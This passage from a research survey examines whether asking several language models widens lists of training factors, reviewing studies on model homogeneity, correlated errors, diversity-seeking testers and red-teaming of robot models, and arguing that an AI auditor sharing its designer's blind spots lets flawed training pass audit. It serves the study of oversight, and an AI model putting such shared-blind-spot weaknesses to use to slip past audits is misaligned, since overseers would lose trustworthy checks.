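The coherence model learned which concepts appear together in papers. The availability model learned to match part of an author's set of concepts to the rest of that author's work. To score a new combination $S$, it compares $S$ with the past work of 39,791 authors and takes the median similarity of the ten closest. Using the median stops one prolific generalist from making an idea look available to a whole community. The ranking combines the two scores,

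$$F_\beta(S)=(1-\beta)\,z_C(S)+\beta\,z_U(S),$$

where $z_C$ is standardized coherence, $z_U$ is standardized unavailability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the search avoids what researchers would think of. The main experiment used $\beta=0.7$, ranked all 3.35 million combinations of three, and kept the top 300. A language model then wrote each one up as a research idea.

To test the scores, the researchers rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025 and checked how many of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers were among the top 10,000 of 1.14 million. With the availability model switched off and only coherence used, the list contained 762 of them, 35.9 times as many as expected by chance.

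The better test of availability uses the 1,411 combinations whose concepts had never appeared together before. Coherence alone found 29 of these, and $\beta=0.4$ found 40, or 3.24 times chance. At $\beta=0.9$, the list contained no 2025 combinations. The improvement is modest, but the test is also unfair to the method because it counts only ideas that researchers had within a year, while the method is meant to find ideas they would not have.

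The next table compares the 300 ideas from each source. Variety is the effective number of different ideas. Ten people with postgraduate degrees rated ten ideas per source. An automated research system then ran experiments on those ideas, and GPT-5.5 ranked the resulting reports.

| Source of combinations | Variety (out of 300) | Human rating | Average rank of reports (0–1, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
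| Coherent but unavailable | 225.2 | 4.03 | 0.633 |
| Claude, separate calls | 56.5 | 4.03 | 0.574 |
| Gemini, separate calls | 97.4 | 3.68 | 0.495 |
| Random | 250.4 | 3.75 | 0.295 |

The search kept most of the variety of random choice without the drop in quality, though ten ideas per source is a small sample. When asked for novel ideas, Claude and Gemini had clustered around interpretability, the popular study of how networks work internally. The clustering got worse as the automated system developed Claude's ten ideas, with the number about interpretability rising from two at the start to eight in the final reports. An engineer who asks a model to refine an odd proposal should therefore keep the original wording.

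A version of this method for training would need a large collection of failure reports and a record of who writes about which factors. It could combine "door motor", "microphone" and "finding a location" even if no robotics team had done so, but it could not produce a factor that has no name, because it only recombines concepts already in the literature.

### Rewarding a tester for new kinds of failure

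Some automated testers keep an archive of past test cases and reward new ones for being different, usually as well as for making the system fail. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, compared such testers with one that sought only failures. The reward for difference raised coverage of failure types from 75% to 86% on a navigation assistant for cars, and from 50% to 60% on harmful requests to chatbots, where random sampling reached 65%. Across all five systems, the better of the two diversity-seeking testers only matched random sampling, at 78%.

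Its advantage over random sampling was that it found more failures. When GPT-4o answered the harmful requests, the diversity-seeking testers found 96 and 114 failures on average, random sampling found 77, and the tester that sought only failures found 216.

Rewarding testers for finding failures can also reduce the variety of their tests. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports that one such tester, once it found a failure, concentrated on altering that test case. A method that spread its tests more evenly produced the most diverse set.

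The closest work to the warehouse robot is *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which searches for simulated scenes that make a robot arm fail. It sorts the scenes by the internal activity of the robot's network at the start of each attempt, and scores a failure higher if the pattern of activity is unfamiliar. Like MetaMuse, it compares effects instead of descriptions. But the 25 numbers that define a scene cover only object positions, the camera, the light and two sets of colours, so sound is still missing.

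In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a model write 90 test scenarios for an airline's customer-service agent from the agent's policy document, then planted seven defects in the agent. The full set of scenarios detected only one. One of the six it missed was the deletion of a rule about cancelling within 24 hours, and none of the scenarios covered that rule.

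Varying the kind of scenario helped a little. Sets of 30 routine scenarios detected nothing, while mixed sets of the same size made six detections in 140 attempts. Five of the six were of a single defect, which made the agent pass every customer to a human, and the unusual scenarios happened to provoke that behaviour. This was a small pilot, but like the other results, it suggests that variety helps when the scenarios differ along a dimension that the fault affects.

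### The cost of stranger proposals

Unusual proposals are more often irrelevant, and their weakness may not be apparent until someone tests them. In the comparison by Artiles and colleagues, people rated random combinations only slightly below the best sources, but the reports based on random combinations ranked far lower.

A low share of useful proposals hardly matters for cache designs, because each design cost about two cents to generate, a simulator could score it automatically, and only 2.28% were unsafe to run. Testing a training factor takes far more work, because someone must build it into the simulator and then retrain the robot or at least test it again. If random words yield 1,000 proposals, five of which matter, and each takes an hour to test, engineers spend 200 hours per useful factor. An ordinary list of 20 with eight useful entries would take two and a half hours per useful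 factor, but the engineers would probably have thought of most of those eight themselves.

A learned predictor can reduce the amount of testing needed by choosing which tests to run. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the log of an agent's own training to predict how an episode would unfold without running the simulator. With the same number of real simulator tests, the best searches using this model found more new failures than the strongest alternatives: 29% more on the parking task, 22% more on the humanoid task and 79% more on the driving task. The failures they found also covered the most clusters of behaviour in almost every comparison.

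Such a predictor is least reliable for confounds. In the warehouse, the hum came from the dock throughout training, so the log has no episodes in which the hum and the dock were separated. The predictor would have to extrapolate to what the robot does when they are, and might filter out the proposal to vary the hum before anyone had tried it.

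## Does asking several different models widen the list?

A factor that almost never appears in one model's answers may be common in another's, because companies train their models on partly different text and tune them differently. In the few direct comparisons, a second model usually adds some factors to the list, and further models add fewer. There is little evidence on whether the added factors include any that people would have missed.

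### Four models and four medical studies

The closest evidence comes from *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. The researchers described four published medical studies and their measured confounders to ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then asked each model to name three confounders that each study had not measured. The table sorts the answers by how many models gave them, with similar phrases merged.

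| Study | All four models | Three | Two | Only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung fibrosis | occupational exposure, genetic predisposition | pollution and similar exposures | lung disease or infection | none |
| Weight loss and back pain | type of work, sleep | none | genetic predisposition, pain medication, earlier injuries | stress, smoking |
| Alzheimer's drugs and survival | none | socioeconomic status, severity of the disease | access to healthcare, lifestyle | diet, sleep, stress, other medicines, other illnesses, keeping to the treatment |
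| Industrial chemicals and high blood pressure | diet | physical activity, toxins at work | none | environmental stressors, genetic predisposition |

That makes 26 factors. All four models named five of them, and ten appeared in only one model's list. Averaged over every possible choice of models, one model supplies 14.3 of the 26, two supply 20, three supply 23.5 and four supply all of them, so each extra model adds fewer new factors. These numbers depend on how factors are merged: for example, if diet, sleep and stress count as part of "lifestyle" in the Alzheimer's study, the total falls to 23.

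Much of the agreement is on factors any epidemiologist would think of. Work appears in 11 of the 12 lists for the three studies other than the Alzheimer's one, and genetic predisposition in seven. The factors that only one model named vary more in quality. Only Gemini suggested that patients might differ in how well they kept to their treatment. This is a serious candidate, since men in the Coronary Drug Project who took their placebo as instructed died less often than those who didn't. ChatGPT's suggestions for the same study were diet, sleep and stress, which would suit almost any study.

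This comparison is too small to settle much. Three answers show only the top of each model's ranking, where typical answers are most likely. Longer lists might overlap less, as the models moved on to rarer factors, or more, as each model named factors the others had already listed. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the results can't show whether a second model added more than asking the first model again in different words would have. They also had no expert list to compare with and didn't test which factors mattered. For example, DeepSeek suggested secondhand smoke for the smoking study, although household smoking was one of the exposures that study was investigating.

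### Misleading cues in photographs

A comparison with longer lists comes from image recognition. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) built a program that looks for objects that mislead models about what is in a picture. For example, Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The program prompts GPT-4o to list objects and background elements that commonly appear in pictures of a hydrant, then compares a model's answers on pictures with and without each one.

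The researchers wanted to know whether their results depended on GPT-4o, so they gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B for 94 kinds of object. For each cue $\tilde f$ from one of these models, they found the cosine similarity to the closest cue $f_i$ on GPT-4o's list:

$$S(\tilde f)=\max_i \cos(f_i,\tilde f).$$

Between 42% and 52% of the second model's proposals scored above 0.7, which usually meant that the first model's list had the same object with a different adjective. Between 62% and 69% scored above 0.5, which meant that they were at least closely related to something on that list. Roughly a third therefore had no close match there.

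Hosseini and colleagues treat this overlap as reassuring because it suggests that a different proposer would have led to similar results. A designer who wants a longer list can welcome the third that doesn't overlap. But the comparison covers only the wording of the proposals, not whether the additional cues misled any model. It also doesn't show how much two lists from GPT-4o would have differed from each other.

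The researchers print the three lists for one animal, the howler monkey. GPT-4o's list has 28 cues, Gemini's 25 and Qwen's 22. Twelve cues appear on all three lists, and together the lists contain 42 different cues, if "branch" is counted with "tree branch" and "log" with "fallen logs". Only Qwen's list includes a snake and a feather, and only GPT-4o's includes bamboo and a banana. Combining the lists therefore gives 50% more cues than the longest single list.

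All 42 cues are things found in a forest. None of the lists includes a fence, a cage or anything else made by people, although many people photograph monkeys in zoos. The lists differ in detail but share this gap, which a count of distinct entries would not reveal. The prompt also limited answers to physical objects visible in the picture, which ruled out cues such as "compression pattern".

### The artificial hivemind and its critics

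The best-known claim that different models give the same answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

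They also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average, these came from about eight different models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering. In the study's main example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three parts of this case.

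The main example, comparisons for time, doesn't hold up as described. In a repeat with 15 newer models, a language model labeled what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and the weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many other comparisons appeared more rarely. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's was 3.3%. Of the 12 topics tested, time was also among those with the least varied answers.

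Their second objection is that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. As a baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret. If the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 of them, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 truly different writers.

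Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the claim that changing how people use models isn't enough and that companies must therefore change how they train them. The original study had tried only one unusual sampling method. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The rewordings clearly spread the answers more evenly, but the evidence that they added ideas is much weaker.

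The critics leave open whether the hivemind is real and don't conclude that models are diverse. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is also more cautiously worded. It describes the two groups as regions of a picture and better sampling as an important part of the solution.

For a list of factors, rare answers matter more than common ones like the river. In the newer models' answers, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models. Adding one of these five to a pool of models would have widened its range of answers a lot. Asking any of the other models for a list might have done the same, since models in earlier experiments also gave more distinct answers when researchers asked for them all at once.

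### Comparing models with people

Neither side of that dispute had human answers to the same requests. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used 390 requests in 13 languages for which volunteers had already written about three answers each. They collected 50 answers to every request from each of 23 open models and measured the average similarity of:

| Two answers from | Average similarity |
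|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Switching models closes about half the gap between asking one model twice and asking two people. This is fairly good evidence that a second model is more useful than a second sample from the first. Some of the remaining gap may come from style, because the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Davey and colleagues checked that length didn't explain the results for a single model, but reported no such check for pairs of different models.

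More variety isn't always an improvement. Only eight of the 253 pairs of models were less alike than people are, and each of those pairs included a very small model whose answers outside English often became nonsense.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) tests coverage more directly. The researchers gave five open models three tasks that people had already done: finding new uses for everyday objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter stories. They counted a human answer as covered if at least one model answer was close to it in meaning. For example, if people suggest using a rope to lasso cattle, make a swing or hold up trousers, a model that offers only the lasso and the swing covers two of the three.

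At a temperature of 1, single models covered 50–55% of the human answers on average, depending on the task. A second group of people, giving the same number of answers, covered about 89%. Pooling the models raised coverage, but each additional model covered fewer new human answers than the last. All five models together gave more answers than the second group but still covered less. The gap was largest for unusual human answers, which suggests that the models tend to miss the same answers.

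This score measures recall against people's answers, so factors that only a model names don't count towards it. Yang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that several models are a poor substitute for several people, at least with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. They don't show whether those models would have added anything the people missed. A designer choosing between a fifth model and a colleague from another department should probably ask the colleague, but a model costs only a few cents, so the designer can ask both.

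### When models are wrong together

Much larger studies compare the mistakes that models make on tests. The simplest measure of error correlation is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong:

$$A=\Pr(\text{same answer}\mid\text{both wrong}).$$

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, whereas random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions usually had more options, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

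The researchers then estimated how agreement varied with the features of each pair. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On HELM, two highly accurate models from different companies would be expected to share more errors than two average models from the same company, so choosing a different supplier doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Wrong answer keys could explain part of the effect of accuracy. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and appear to share an error.

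Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, therefore compares the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected of two independent models that are equally accurate:

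$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

$\kappa_p$ is 0 when two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 when they agree completely. For example, suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3% ($0.2\times0.2/3$), so their expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is 0.653. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa_p$ is $(0.80-0.653)/(1-0.653)$, or about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities each model gives to the options instead of just its final choice.

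Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. The harder questions in the tests explained little of this trend.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure for forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Across pairs of models, the errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation among people at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

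That comparison is much weaker than it looks. Both errors contain the same outcome $o$, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$ have nothing to do with each other. In that case,

$$\operatorname{corr}(p_1-o,\;p_2-o)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(o)}{\operatorname{Var}(o)+\operatorname{Var}(p)}.$$

If 30% of the events happen, the outcome has a variance of 0.21. If two people pick their forecasts at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors then have a correlation of $0.21/0.25$, or 0.84, even though they share no beliefs. The human figures aren't a fair comparison because they came from different questions. The study's better evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

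Spiro also compared the models' errors with those human forecasters made before ChatGPT was released. Across five subjects, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87, and both groups overestimated technology questions by 25 points. This is at most weak evidence that models learn people's biases from the text people write, because there were only five subjects, the shared outcomes also affect this correlation, and it fell to −0.28 on questions settled after the release.

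### From shared mistakes to shared omissions

Test results are only indirect evidence about lists, because a multiple-choice question supplies the options, while a model making a list has to produce them itself. Two models may pick the same wrong option because it is tempting, but a model leaves out the hum of the dock's motor because the idea never comes up. Two models with the same knowledge could also leave out different things.

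Pooling lists also differs arithmetically from averaging forecasts. Averaging three forecasts improves them only if their errors partly cancel, so highly correlated errors remove most of the benefit. A pooled list includes the hum if even one model names it. Short lists also leave out mostly the same things, whatever their authors know, as the imaginary warehouse C showed. Formulas for how often independently written programs fail together are more useful when one model designs the training and another audits it.

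Still, learning from similar text and similar example answers could lead models both to make similar mistakes and to leave out similar factors. The test results therefore give some reason to expect shared omissions, but they don't measure how many there are.

### What a second and third model could add

Imagine that 40 factors matter for the warehouse robot and that every model names ten of them. Three simple cases show how much the total could vary:

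- *Independent lists*: each model names a random ten of the 40.
- *Common core*: all models name the same eight, and each adds two that no other model names.
- *Common pool*: each model names a random ten from the same 15 and never names the other 25.

| Models asked | Independent lists | Common core | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 12 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 14 | 14.4 |
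| 10 | 37.7 | 28 | 15.0 |

The second and third models together add about 13 factors when overlap is low, but only four or five when it is high. The entries for independent lists and the common pool are calculated as $N(1-(1-10/N)^n)$, where $n$ is the number of models and $N$ is the number of factors they draw from (40 for independent lists and 15 for the common pool).

The overlap between two lists is a poor guide to how many factors ten models would find. In this example, the first two lists have 67% of their combined entries in common when the models share a common core, and 50% when they draw from a common pool. A designer who tried only two models would therefore expect more factors from the common pool. But the pool can never supply more than 15, while with a common core each new model adds two.

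Asking more new models and checking whether they still add items is more informative. In the medical comparison, the additions fell from about six to 2.5, but four models with three answers each are too few to show where the total would level off. Yang and colleagues found diminishing gains that look more like the result of models drawing on a common pool, although they measured only how much of the human list the models recovered.

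### Which differences between models matter

Models from different companies seem to overlap somewhat less. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) reports that models from the same family were 2.3 times as likely to invent matching concepts for the same item as models from different providers. The difference was large for Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models, but OpenAI's models matched each other slightly less often than they matched other companies' models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, some of the most similar pairs also came from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity score of 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o.

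Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture shared more errors. But these models often share training data too, so the architecture may not be the cause. Goel and colleagues looked at Mamba, which processes text very differently from most language models, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. This fits the evidence that later training narrows a model's answers. It may therefore help to include a base model, or one with lighter tuning, among the models proposing factors. Nobody seems to have tested this on lists of factors, and a base model is harder to direct.

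Weaker models share fewer errors with the best ones, but often because their answers are worse. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026), in which five models took turns adding research ideas to a shared chain, concluded that using models from more vendors wasn't enough unless the models were also capable. The most useful second model to ask is probably nearly as good as the first and has a different training history.

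Differences in training data should matter most in principle, because a model is unlikely to name a confound it couldn't have learned about in training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data, or text written by other models, may explain why models converge, but they didn't test this. None of these comparisons varied only the training data, which would require training models for that purpose.

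The evidence is thinnest on whether combining models that take in different kinds of data widens the list. In SpurLens, all three proposers worked from a written request, not from the pictures. A model given a recording from the warehouse might mention the hum even if a text-only model never would, but these studies didn't try anything similar.

Changing the method of generating ideas may change the list more than switching to another company's model. Artiles and colleagues built a search for ideas that researchers are unlikely to have, and compared the combinations of concepts it found with those proposed by Claude and Gemini. The two models overlapped more with each other than either did with the search, whether they wrote their ideas separately or all at once. An engineer who has already asked two leading models for a plain list may therefore gain more by asking one of them for ideas based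 on random words than by sending the same request to a third model.

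## What happens when one prior both designs and audits training?

An audit after training is meant to catch factors that the designers forgot to vary. But the auditor, the person or model that decides what to test and judges the results, also works from a list of factors. If the auditor is the model that advised the designers, or one with similar habits, both lists may omit the same factor, such as the hum of the dock's motor.

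### From a missing factor to a passed audit

With the box-carrying robot, the failure takes four steps:

1. *Design.* The engineers ask a model what to vary in training. It names the lighting, the floor, the boxes and twenty other things, but not sound. The motor therefore hums at the open dock in every training run.
2. *Training.* The robot learns to head for the hum, which earns full reward under every lamp and on every floor.
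3. *Writing the tests.* The engineers ask the model for audit scenarios. It suggests dimmer lamps, wet floors and boxes in new colours. The hum still comes from the dock in all of them.
4. *Judging the results.* The robot delivers every box, and the model reports that it passed.

The judge in the last step correctly finds no errors, because the results contain none. A robot that follows the hum would pass every scenario, and so would one that follows the dock's marking. Passing therefore gives the engineers no evidence about which one they have built, though they will probably trust the robot more after the audit.

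An audit mainly needs to catch factors the designers missed, since a factor they varied properly is unlikely to cause much trouble. The number of factors that both the designers and the auditor miss therefore matters more than the number the auditor misses overall.

### Two draws from one prior

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. For critical systems such as flight control, they considered having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failures.

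Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a proposer drawn from some prior leaves out factor $x$. (In the original, it is the share of programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$.) If a designer and an auditor from the same prior work separately, they both miss $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. For a randomly chosen factor, the chance that both miss it is

$$E[\theta^2]=(E[\theta])^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

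If the two proposers' omissions were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every factor is equally easy to miss. In any realistic case, some factors are easier to miss than others, so two proposers from one prior miss more of the same factors than independent proposers would.

Suppose the designer and auditor share a prior that misses half of the factors that matter with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. Each then misses 50% of the factors on average. If their misses were independent, 25% of the factors would be missed by both, but the actual figure is $(0.01+0.81)/2$, or 41%. The auditor therefore misses 82% of what the designer missed (41% divided by 50%), because nine in ten of the designer's omissions come from the half with the 0.9 miss rate, where the auditor also does badly.

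The size of the problem depends on how much $\theta$ varies. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, equally likely condition. Both land tails 26% of the time, hardly more than the 25% expected if they were independent.

A low average failure rate gives little protection when some inputs are much harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee also considered hypothetical programs that fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000, with most of the failures on a few difficult inputs. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the uneven difficulty, it took 17 programs to reach that rate.

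Adding auditors from the same prior helps slowly. In the example with 0.1 and 0.9, five such auditors would all miss 53% of the designer's omissions, compared with 3% for five independent auditors. How the team combines its lists also matters. Eckhardt and Lee show that if more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If three auditors each have a 90% chance of missing the hum, the team drops it 97% of the time when it keeps only factors that at least two auditors name, and 73% of the time when it keeps every factor that anyone names.

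These results are averages over many possible designers and auditors, so a particular pair can be lucky and miss entirely different things. The values of 0.1 and 0.9 are invented, since nobody seems to have measured $\theta$ for training factors. A team could estimate it for known factors by asking a model many times to list what to vary, but not for factors that nobody has thought of.

### Auditors with different weaknesses

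Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods. With a designer from prior $A$ and an auditor from prior $B$, the chance that both miss a factor is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B]=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so an auditor can in theory do better than an independent one. The table uses the same designer as the earlier example with different auditors. The last column is the share of the designer's omissions that the auditor also misses.

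| Auditor | Misses, designer's easy half | Misses, designer's hard half | Misses overall | Both miss | Designer's omissions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prior | 10% | 90% | 50% | 41% | 82% |
| No pattern | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% | 18% |
| Worse but different | 95% | 25% | 60% | 16% | 32% |

The auditor in the bottom row is worse overall than the designer's own model, but it catches far more of what the designer missed. A team that picks its auditor by overall score could easily reject it.

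Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) concede in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that two programs for the same job may rarely have opposite weaknesses. They are more hopeful about finding faults in a single program, which is closer to auditing. Running a program on random inputs is very different from reading through its code, so faults that are hard to find one way may be easy to find the other way. When a team repeats the same procedure, the variance formula applies again, and each repetition finds fewer new faults than it would if the repetitions were independent.

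They add that finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a program reliable, because some faults cause far more failures than others. So they repeat the calculation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail. A training team should likewise weight each factor by how often it would mislead the robot in use. An auditor that catches ten harmless oddities but misses the hum has done little for safety.

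These formulas all assume that the designer and the auditor work separately. If the auditor reads the designer's list first, it might look for things the list leaves out or repeat the same ideas.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, each working alone, write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

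Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line, an omission much like leaving a factor off a list. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams did not prevent them.

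The experiment can't show how much the shared mistakes came from the students' similar habits of thought and how much from the problem, parts of which may have been hard for anyone. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and testing remove one-off slips more easily, leaving mostly the shared mistakes. Something similar could happen with training factors, because colleagues will quickly point out that a designer forgot to vary the lamp but won't notice a missing hum if they would have forgotten it too.

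*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The study gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screening. Of these, 27 never failed on a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

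Using different programming languages did little to prevent identical failures. Of 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can enclose them.

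Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 56% of all failures. Voting could not remove the shared geometric mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests. Similarly, an audit is good at catching one proposer's unusual mistake but poor at catching a misconception that the proposer and auditor share.

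Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 models on 224 programming problems. They measured the improvement from majority voting as a share of the improvement expected if the models failed independently.

| Programs in each vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
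| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All from one kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model therefore mattered much more than changing the prompt, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. For auditing, this suggests that telling the designer's model to think differently is a poor substitute for using another model. Random roles and fixed steps changed a model's ideas more in the earlier experiments, but those experiments measured variety rather than shared failures.

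The researchers also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. More overlap there would be worrying because overlooked confounds tend to be unusual, but most of the increase may come from how they measured overlap. Their score equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$, where $T$ is the number of tests. The score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, so the implied correlation rose only from roughly 0.68 to 0.77.

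In this study, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The tasks may explain the conflict. The weaker models shared simple faults, such as methods too slow for large inputs, which the strongest models avoided. On multiple-choice tests, two good models may be left with the same few plausible wrong answers. The most reliable pair in the coding study was right 97% of the time, slightly less often than its better member alone, so choosing a strong auditor still matters.

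An important similarity between writing a program and listing training factors is that nobody supplies the options, so the programmer has to think of each special case. But many of the failures were errors in calculation or design, not forgotten cases. The studies are therefore good evidence that people and models working separately fail together, but only moderate evidence about how often they would leave out the same training factors.

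### A hazard-analysis tool that analysed itself

The closest case to one prior both designing and auditing comes from safety engineering. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built in which language models carry out STPA, a standard method for finding hazards. In STPA, the analyst lists the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, the parts of the system that control other parts, and the ways each control action could be unsafe. The researchers then had the tool analyse its own design.

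They scored the result against their own 29 principles. Twenty-one concern the quality of an analysis, and eight concern the infrastructure around it, such as keeping a log of every call to a model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 and all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered only 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. When the Claude models analysed a different AI tool for reviewing code, they again covered all eight, although that tool's description didn't mention logging.

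Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models recovered the principles from the design, but the prompt listed all the principles and a program gave credit for matching keywords, so the models could have earned credit by copying. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini covered more of the eight principles without the list (an average of 4.7 over three runs) than with it (3.0). That check used only the weaker pair of models, though, so it is little evidence about the perfect score.

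Even a fair test of this kind would only measure how many problems on the researchers' own list the models find, so it couldn't reveal a blind spot that the models share with the researchers. A self-audit is still worth running to check whether a model finds the problems its designers know about, since the weaker pair often couldn't.

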